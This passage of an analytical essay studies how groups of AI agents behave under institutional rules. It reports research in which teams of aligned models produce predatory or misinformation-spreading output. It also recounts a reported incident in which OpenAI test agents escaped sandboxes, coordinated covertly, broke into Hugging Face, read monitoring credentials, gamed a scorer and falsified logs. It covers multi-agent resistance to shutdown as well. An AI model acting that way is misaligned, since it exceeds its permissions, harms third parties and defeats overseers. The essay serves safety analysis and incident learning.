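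The size of the effect should be treated with caution because the institution punished specialisation and concentration, the same measures the researchers used to assess collusion. The sellers also received a notice every round that told them to diversify across products and reported their progress, so it is not surprising that they diversified. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice rather than the fines, and a fourth group with the notices but no fines would have helped to separate the two. The fall in profits also does not show how much buyers gained, because the fines themselves reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents might learn to satisfy the fixed thresholds without competing properly.

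The institution also had to punish often. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 markets. If deterrence had worked perfectly, it would have issued hardly any fines. Punishing violations after they happen may be acceptable in a market, where a few rounds of high prices do limited damage, but it would be a poor way to prevent wrong doses, because the first one could kill someone.

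Sanctions help with only some kinds of partial alignment. They can influence a reward-seeking agent if the institution controls something the agent wants, as it did in the experiment, where the agents had instructions to pursue profit. A fine cannot prevent scattered, unintended errors, and it would correct a shared bias only if someone had already recognised the bias as a violation. Penalties might also discourage agents from reporting their own mistakes, which is why the Navy commended the sailor who had lost a tool. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem because every seller's output was public. The clinic-software firm would have to find the defects first, and it might do best to penalise only those that an agent failed to report.

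### Testing institutions instead of trusting them

Törnberg, writing in November 2026, wants researchers to study such arrangements systematically. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents. Each comes with a way in which it could go wrong:

| Principle | Example in a journal for AI agents | Possible failure |
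|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to shared goods | Submitting a paper costs credits that reviewing earns | Careless reviews, or reviewers who trade favours |
| Authority is accountable | Editors keep their posts by performing well, and authors can appeal | Editors become conformist or entrenched |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, not whether it is important | Poorer coordination |
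| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing others' | Shared training data still produces the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replications and challenges | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose the research goals and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
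| The institution adapts | Researchers compare rules and revise them | Informal habits get round the formal rules |

Törnberg warns that these principles may not transfer to AI agents, but AI institutions are easier to study than human ones. Two countries with different laws also differ in their people, wealth and history, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the laws. With AI agents, researchers can put identical populations under two sets of rules, give them the same tasks, and repeat the comparison as often as their budget allows. Using papers with known errors would provide the independent answers that Waites's study lacked.

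These experiments would need separate measures of what a group of agents can achieve and whether it keeps to its assigned purposes, because an institution might speed up research while making its agents harder to control. Törnberg adds that an experiment can show whether agents follow the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal meant to put some of the principles into practice, and discloses running it. The article describes the design but reports no results, so it adds only a plan for gathering evidence. The clinic-software firm could run a small version of the plan. It could give the same agents the same few hundred tickets under its present rules and under stricter ones, plant the same dose errors in both runs, and count how many reach a test release in each. Shen and colleagues have already compared groups of agents with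 single agents, and their results are much less encouraging for the optimists.

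## The case that a group of aligned models need not be aligned

Sceptics agree with the optimists that structure matters, but they argue that it can also do harm. A group of models may produce something that any one of its members would have refused to produce if asked alone. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes two ways this could happen. Contact with the group may make the members less aligned, as when OpenAI's agents, in July 2026, cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. Or the group as a whole may be less aligned than its members, even if none of them has changed. The best experimental evidence so far concerns the second possibility.

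### One consultant against a consultancy

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single models and to groups made of copies of the same model. In ten of the tasks, a client asks a simulated consultancy for a plan to raise profits or cut costs, and the most profitable plan would hurt somebody. The researchers based each scenario on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In the group version, managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The researchers gave the single model a list of the same roles and told it to imagine their deliberations before writing.

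The researchers gave the other two tasks to a software team. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For these tasks, the researchers could run the finished program and count the false articles it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

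Judging a proposal is harder. Seven models from different developers scored each one from 1 to 7 for ethics, using questions adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on average. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals score high on ethics without producing anything. When the team removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22% of the original gap.

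| Ethics of proposals, Opus 4.1 | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Social media growth, without refusals (1–7) | 6.53 | 3.41 |
| Painkiller sales, without refusals (1–7) | 5.16 | 3.42 |
| 74 sampled proposals, AI graders (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| The same 74 proposals, human raters (0–1) | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The human raters did not know who had written each proposal. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out, so cautious wording earned no credit. They were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal. The gap in their ratings is somewhat smaller than the gap in the AI graders' ratings, but still large.

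In the loan scenario, a bank explains that its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. It wants to attract more of these borrowers and be able to defend itself against charges of predatory lending. The single agent refused and proposed helping customers improve their finances. The group proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping documents ready for the regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

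The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results provide little evidence about routine work. They also made no comparison with humans. The actions of real organisations inspired the scenarios, and a human consultancy might not have scored any better than the AI one.

### How the objections got lost

Transcripts from the experiments suggest two main reasons for the gap. The first is that dividing a task among agents also divides the thinking about it. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents whose job was to search the web or project revenue did only that job. Agents also tended to ignore any constraint that the manager had not written into their subtask. In the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 group runs relied on a language model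 alone.

In one of the group runs, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles with the *highest* misinformation scores first. False stories made up 88% of the group's recommendations and 20% of a single agent's, so both failed the task, which allowed less than 5%. The group's failure looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to spread falsehoods, because a team of fact-checkers would want the worst articles at the top. As with the *Mars Polar Lander*, nobody had made sure that the parts worked together.

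The second reason is that objections did not reach the agents who needed to act on them. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. They also stopped writing to agents who refused to take part. The agent writing the final proposal therefore received messages mostly from agents willing to help. None of this requires a bad motive. At the clinic-software firm, a manager agent trying to close tickets might send fewer of them to a coder that keeps objecting, just because the other coders finish sooner.

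Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of eight agents would refuse a harmful request 80% of the time, independently of the others. If one willing agent is enough for the work to go ahead, the group does the harmful work in 83% of cases, compared with 20% for a single agent:

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83

If any agent can stop the work instead, all eight have to agree, and the group goes ahead about three times in a million:

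0.2^8 ≈ 0.000003

Copies of one model would not decide independently, so the real difference would be smaller. If every agent has a veto and each wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, the group would also block about 15% of its legitimate work. But the same eight agents can be much safer or much more dangerous than one, depending on how the group handles a refusal.

Agents that stayed in the conversation often went along with unethical proposals from other agents. They added warnings or compliance paperwork instead of rejecting the proposals, perhaps because they had been trained to be helpful. In the software team, one coder devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second coder had already written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two were inconsistent.

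### When everyone expects someone else to check

Each coding agent needed another agent's approval, so the software team had reviewers from the start. The reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work. Shen and colleagues also say that "naive review-based interventions" did not close the gap, but they give no figures for this, so it is weak evidence about how much a well-designed review could achieve.

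They suspect that a reviewer can even make things worse, because each agent assumes that ethics is someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, which John Darley and Bibb Latané made famous in 1968 with experiments on bystanders in emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which builds on the work of Shen and colleagues, treats it as a cause of misalignment in teams whose members are individually aligned.

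The effect could cancel out the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that a lone reviewer misses one defect in ten. The firm adds a second, and each now works less carefully because the other is there, so that each misses four in ten. Even if their misses are independent, the two together let more defects through than one did:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The second reviewer helps only if each still misses fewer than about 32% of the defects, the square root of one in ten. A firm that already plants test defects could measure this by telling the reviewer, in half of the tests, that it is the only one.

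*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect in 22,500 interactions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. The models had to choose between working out an answer for themselves and going along with the easy one. They did not exchange live messages, so the experiment measures how a model reacts to a supposed group rather than what happens inside a working one. The evidence that AI groups lose track of constraints and ignore objectors is stronger than the evidence that their members make less effort because others are present.

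### Better models or better structure?

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents organized as hierarchies, around a central hub, in flat structures or with random connections. These differences had little effect on ethics. The share of agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics mattered more. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 groups of two, four and eight agents also scored similarly for ethics, at roughly 0.75 to 0.85, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

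Changing the model had a much larger effect. The team repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. All scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Groups' business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Groups' business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
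| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap between groups and single agents nearly closed because the groups improved. But most of the groups' business advantage also disappeared, so a company would have less reason to use a group. In the car plant and election scenarios, a few Opus 4.5 groups still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

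In the news task the gap did not change, because the new model made single agents and groups more careful by the same amount. That does not mean the better model was no help. Both improved by 0.213, so the Opus 4.5 groups scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent had:

0.213 − 0.142 = 0.071

The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. GPT-4.1 scored badly both alone and in a group, so there was no clear gap between the two. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their groups did not work well enough for a fair test. The team also scored the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification and found differences in only some scenarios, such as the loan one. The evidence that groups are less ethical than their members therefore comes mainly from Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, two Claude models from 2025.

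A model upgrade removed about 90% of the gap in the consultancy, while rearranging the agents did very little. This suggests that better models help more than better structure, but the comparison is unfair. The 90 consultancies differed in size, roles and who could email whom, not in the safeguards that optimists recommend, such as an auditor with the power to reject a proposal.

The GPT-4.1 result also shows why we should not judge an institution by the gap alone. The gap could be zero because the single agent would have proposed the predatory loans too, and how the whole group behaves is what matters to the bank's customers. The clinic-software firm should upgrade its model if it can and then test the complete team again, because the news task shows that improving a single agent may not remove the harm done by the group.

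### Agents that would wait alone but not together

A similar problem arises with human control. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people stop or correct it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

They start from an older model of a single agent that is unsure whether people would want what it is about to do. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average:

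0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits, a person who knows the answer will approve the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 6:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent waits because it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgement. It has less reason to wait if it is nearly sure of the answer or thinks the person often makes mistakes.

A second agent can change this calculation. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries each have an AI system responding to a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the payoff to one system, depending on what the other does:

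| This system | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, waiting is best, so each is correctable alone. Waiting is also best when the other waits, and both then receive 6. But if the other is going to act, acting first is worth 3 and waiting only 2. Both systems may therefore act without permission and receive 3 each, although both would have preferred to wait together. If *q* is the chance that the other system acts, waiting is better when

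6 − 4*q* > 4 − *q*, so *q* < 2/3

With these payoffs, a system keeps waiting unless it is fairly confident that the other will act. Agrawal and colleagues call the group uncorrectable because the bad outcome is stable, even though the good outcome is stable too.

The countries in this example are rivals, but the problem can also arise between agents that want the same thing. Agrawal and colleagues show that correctability carries over to a group of any size if the effects of the agents' actions add up. It may not carry over when the actions interact. In one version of their model, an agent waits as long as the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent whose action is worth 0.4 would wait. If another agent is already acting, and combining the two actions adds 0.15, the value rises to 0.55 and the waiting agent goes ahead.

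Something like this could happen at the clinic-software firm if two agents each prepare half of a change to the patient database. Both would normally wait for approval. But if one half has already gone live, the records may be unusable until the other half follows, so the second agent has a strong reason not to wait. The firm could avoid this by making changes independent of each other, or by requiring a single approval for both halves.

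Agrawal and colleagues call the result for simple addition "knife-edge" because small departures from addition remove the guarantee. But an agent with an action worth 0.1 would still wait after the same change, so a small interaction matters only for agents that were already close to acting. The paper's detailed analysis covers two agents that calculate payoffs precisely, and it includes no tests of language models. The result is best read as a reason not to assume that a group will stop when told to just because each member would.

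### Other failures of groups

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for 15 kinds of group failure in controlled simulations. They kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom. In repeated discussions, a majority could wear down a moderator who initially disagreed with it. When the researchers marked one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's plan.

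Agents also kept to their assigned roles when they should have stopped to ask a question. They performed worst when instructions were moderately unclear, as many tickets at a real software firm probably are. They could follow very clear instructions and adapt to very vague ones, but with partial instructions they did neither well. The researchers designed each simulation to look for a particular failure, so the results show that ordinary agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they would in a typical company.

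Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small, informal simulation in which such a failure appeared in some setups but not others. Five agents with different jobs had to deal with an outage at a medical customer. Each passed on a version of events that suited its own role, and the company's records ended up obscuring that the customer was owed a review and a credit. The agents did not correct the records even after they had all received the decisive evidence. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake. Several earlier versions of the simulation also produced no failure. In some of those, all the agents could read and edit the same document, which is an easy change for any company to make.

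### Were these groups built to be safe?

Optimists can reply that Shen and colleagues tested groups designed to produce output. No agent had the job of protecting the bank's borrowers, and an agent that objected could not stop the proposal. In Waites's system, the Corroborator could reject a draft, and the Composer could not stop writing to it. A human bank would probably also behave badly if it let its sales staff ignore the compliance department, but few people would take that as evidence that compliance departments are useless.

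This is a good reply, and Shen and colleagues partly accept it. They write that a group of aligned agents is not aligned unless its designers build it to preserve the overall constraints, and they leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work. *Aligning AI Teams* also offers the optimists some support. Like an earlier paper by Naumov and Tao, it concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility.

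Still, the sceptics are right about what happens by default. Companies usually set up groups of agents to get more work done, and the groups in these experiments resemble the ones companies already use. Putting one agent in charge also brings back some of the risk a group was meant to reduce, because the institution then depends heavily on that agent's judgement. If that agent is wrong, the others may follow it, given the deference that Huang and colleagues observed.

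An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same model the same tasks under four arrangements:

1. a single agent, with as much computing time as the groups;
2. a group built for output, like those of Shen and colleagues;
3. the same group with a reviewer that sees the whole task and can only give advice;
4. the same group with a reviewer that sees the whole task and can block the result.

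The researchers would need to include legitimate tasks, because a reviewer that blocks everything would get a perfect ethics score. They should also keep the final tasks secret from whoever designs the safeguards, and repeat the test with a stronger model and with models from other developers. If ethics scores on the 0 to 1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two arrangements with 80% probability would take about 100 runs of each:

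16 × 0.25² ÷ 0.1² = 100

The optimists would be right if the fourth group behaved at least as well as the single agent while keeping most of the extra output and blocking little legitimate work. The sceptics would have the better case if the fourth group still behaved worse than the single agent, or if it caught up only because the reviewer had stopped it from doing anything useful. If the third and fourth groups did equally well, the second group's main problem was probably that nobody was looking at the whole task. If only the fourth did well, the reviewer's power to block work made the difference.

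## Whether institutions act on warnings: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A reviewer who can block work is useful only if they recognise warnings and act on them. High-reliability theorists think organisations can learn to do this by treating small failures as clues to larger ones. Perrow and Sagan are more doubtful, because warnings are hard to tell apart from noise and people often have reasons to explain them away. In 2026 OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings before its agents broke into another company, which makes the incident a good test of this disagreement.

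### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for none. But the damage was slight, tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and there was a second ring behind the first. So NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, accepted the risk and kept flying. When a later flight had worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

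The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule, but they had mostly followed the rules and documented each decision. That makes the process hard to stop, since no single step looks reckless to the people taking it. (Perrow put more of the blame on managers who overrode their engineers.)

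On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers questioned the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The rings had suffered damage on warm flights as well as cold ones, so the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four flights with rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about one in 300:

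(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

NASA already had these data, but nobody at the meeting had put them together in this way.

### Six weeks of signs

In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the July incident to the spring, when it was training and testing several research models it did not plan to release. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and for many tasks OpenAI gave it no access to the internet or to other agents. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

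On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in this service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet as well. OpenAI then had several chances to realise what was happening:

| Date | What people or security tools noticed | Who knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
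| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity in the research network, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the shared service, then signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Security responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
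| 16–17 July | A public announcement by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, that someone had broken in | Everyone | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Security responders | Began stopping the tests, and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

Information did not reliably pass from one group to the next. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the stronger "should have".

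### The intrusion

The hacking test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking. That was reasonable, because the filters would have blocked the behavior the test was meant to measure.

But the test ran without other protections that OpenAI had. These included the instructions it gives its products to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. The monitor could have raised an alarm without interfering with the work and spoiling the results. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

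About a day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated, about 700 joined the attack, and over 90% of those active at its peak took part.

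The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

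Much of this began with tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Their behavior looks like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but with hundreds of agents helping one another.

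Some agents objected to the attack. One called it clearly unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated, then took a fellow agent's "GO" on the message board as permission and went ahead. On an aircraft carrier, an objection from the lowest-ranking sailor stops the landing, but here the attack continued without the agents that left. None of the objections OpenAI quotes were addressed to a person.

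### Had OpenAI come to see this as normal?

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the closest match to *Challenger*. Responders had seen agents acting outside their limits and had found out where the activity came from. OpenAI does not give their reasons for continuing. Because this was a hacking test, they may have taken an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working. But the test had already failed OpenAI's original standard, which was that these agents should have no contact with one another.

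OpenAI did act after the outage. On 5 July, the day after the outage began, it took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, and on 6 July it told the service's developer about the flaw. However, these software repairs did nothing about the agents' willingness to break out when they were stuck. Similarly, OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in itself "primarily as a security issue".

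In other respects Vaughan's idea fits less well. NASA and Thiokol formally reviewed the O-ring damage repeatedly over four years, and many of the same people knew its history. At OpenAI the whole sequence took weeks, and different people saw different parts of it. There is no sign that anyone with all the facts decided that agents could contact each other without permission. The incident is closer to the case of the Davis-Besse memo, which circulated for over a year without producing a warning. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, which she called *structural secrecy*. Dividing an organisation into units and ranks can hide information even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

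Ignoring a warning may also have been more dangerous at OpenAI than at NASA, because a model, unlike an O-ring, can learn from misbehaviour that goes uncorrected. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. This probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The same model was trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour, but if it did, each week of delay gave the model more time to learn that behaviour.

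### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the incident, and considerable evidence supports this reading. One service supplied many agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and Perrow associates this kind of shared component with complexity. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The attack also moved quickly. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

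But the incident lacked the tight coupling that Perrow's theory requires. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any point and lost little except time, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. OpenAI also had two weeks to respond between the alert of 27 June and the break-in, while the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes. The incident also doesn't fit Perrow's ideal case, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong, because OpenAI restarted the test two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its network.

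Downer's idea of an epistemic accident fits the agents' first escape better. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it would contain the agents, but they found weaknesses nobody had known about. By late May, however, OpenAI had strong evidence against that belief, so the belief was no longer well founded.

Perrow's best reply would be the one he gave about Davis-Besse, that a warning stands out only in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff dealt with in June, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how unusual this one looked. Still, stopping a test is cheap compared with breaking into another company. Suppose that a day's pause would have cost $50,000 and that a breach would cost $20 million. Pausing would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.25% chance of preventing the breach:

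50,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0025

The Navy tolerates false alarms on a carrier deck for the same reason. With these invented numbers, the responders would have had to be very confident that the activity was harmless. They already knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved.

The Foundation's essay goes further than Perrow and argues that people should almost welcome such accidents, because they prompt reform while the damage is small. Its example is the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that in 1988 disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Within five weeks the United States had announced an emergency response team, but it started with four part-time workers, and it took until about 2005 to build a working but patchy network of such teams around the world. *Normal Accidents* recommends tolerating and improving several risky systems, including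 aircraft and chemical plants, so the essay is wrong to claim that Perrow never considered living with accidents when redesign would cost more.

Small accidents are useful only to an institution that learns from them, and OpenAI had already had smaller ones in May and June. On balance, the evidence supports the high-reliability theorists' view that this incident was preventable. It gives less support to their belief that organisations can learn the habits that prevent accidents, because OpenAI had skilled staff, plenty of money and a plan for responding to safety incidents, and the incident still happened. Sagan's account of blocked learning explains that failure better than complexity does.

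### Would an earlier alarm have helped?

OpenAI writes that its "currently deployed" reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor is the August version, which OpenAI had improved with knowledge of the incident. The version it was running elsewhere before July might have done worse.

A security tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and the responders had correctly traced it to the agents. Even a perfect monitor would only have produced another alarm, and OpenAI lacked a clear duty to act on alarms. In Leveson's terms, it had feedback, but it's unclear which controller was responsible for using it. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

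The missing instructions may have mattered more. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software setup from its products and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary. The July test also launched tens of thousands of agents, so if even one in a thousand still tried to break out, there would be dozens of attempts, and a message board would let one agent's success spread to the rest.

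### What OpenAI has changed

The most important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody had established that it should stop. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar problem before the *Challenger* launch. They were used to having to prove that flying was safe, but this time they felt they had to prove that it was unsafe.

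It is uncertain whether the new rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders could not have dismissed that alert as false, because they had confirmed the activity was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so someone must decide in advance that unauthorised contact between agents is that severe. OpenAI lists such contact among the behaviours that may require escalation, but in August it was still developing the severity levels.

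Staff could also gradually stop following the rule. If they receive 20 severe alerts a day and 19 are false, they will get used to finding harmless explanations. OpenAI could check for this by occasionally staging a realistic alert and recording whether anyone pauses the work.

Other changes address the causes of the incident. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the attack. Because the incident began with impossible tasks, OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A costly delay is better evidence that the company took the incident seriously than a plan is, but it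 doesn't show that the plan will work.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether new models posed catastrophic dangers. The *Financial Times* reported in August that it had, and OpenAI denied this on 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) now includes an apology for repeating the story, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn it. It is undisputed that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain.

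TNW reasonably argues that dividing the work this way puts the people who assess a danger next to the people who build the models. A central team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them. But OpenAI's problem in June was that several groups each knew only part of what was happening, and dividing responsibility by subject could make that worse unless somebody sees all the warnings together. OpenAI also says it is centralising its incident response, which might solve the problem however the Preparedness team is organised.

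The clinic-software firm could apply the same lesson at little cost by logging every time an agent steps outside its limits and having one employee read the whole log each week. To guard against normalisation, that employee should compare each entry with the limit the firm originally set rather than with the last departure it accepted.

### Who investigates

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It also invited an independent assessment of its models' behaviour. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI.

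Their agreement left out most of what an accident investigator would want to know about the organisation. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and concentrated on the final week. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, OpenAI's planned remedies and OpenAI's own investigation. The public account of who at OpenAI missed which warning therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

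The investigators faced other limits as well:

- They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
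- The evidence ran to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Those the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

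OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate, giving them unredacted transcripts and letting them question its researchers. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent, and they learned things that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. But they spoke in depth to nine researchers, whereas the *Challenger* commission interviewed more than 160 people and could choose its questions without NASA's permission. Without that kind of record, Vaughan could not have reconstructed how NASA came to accept the damage.

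METR had already proposed a higher standard, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators could run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

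### What companies have to report

Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

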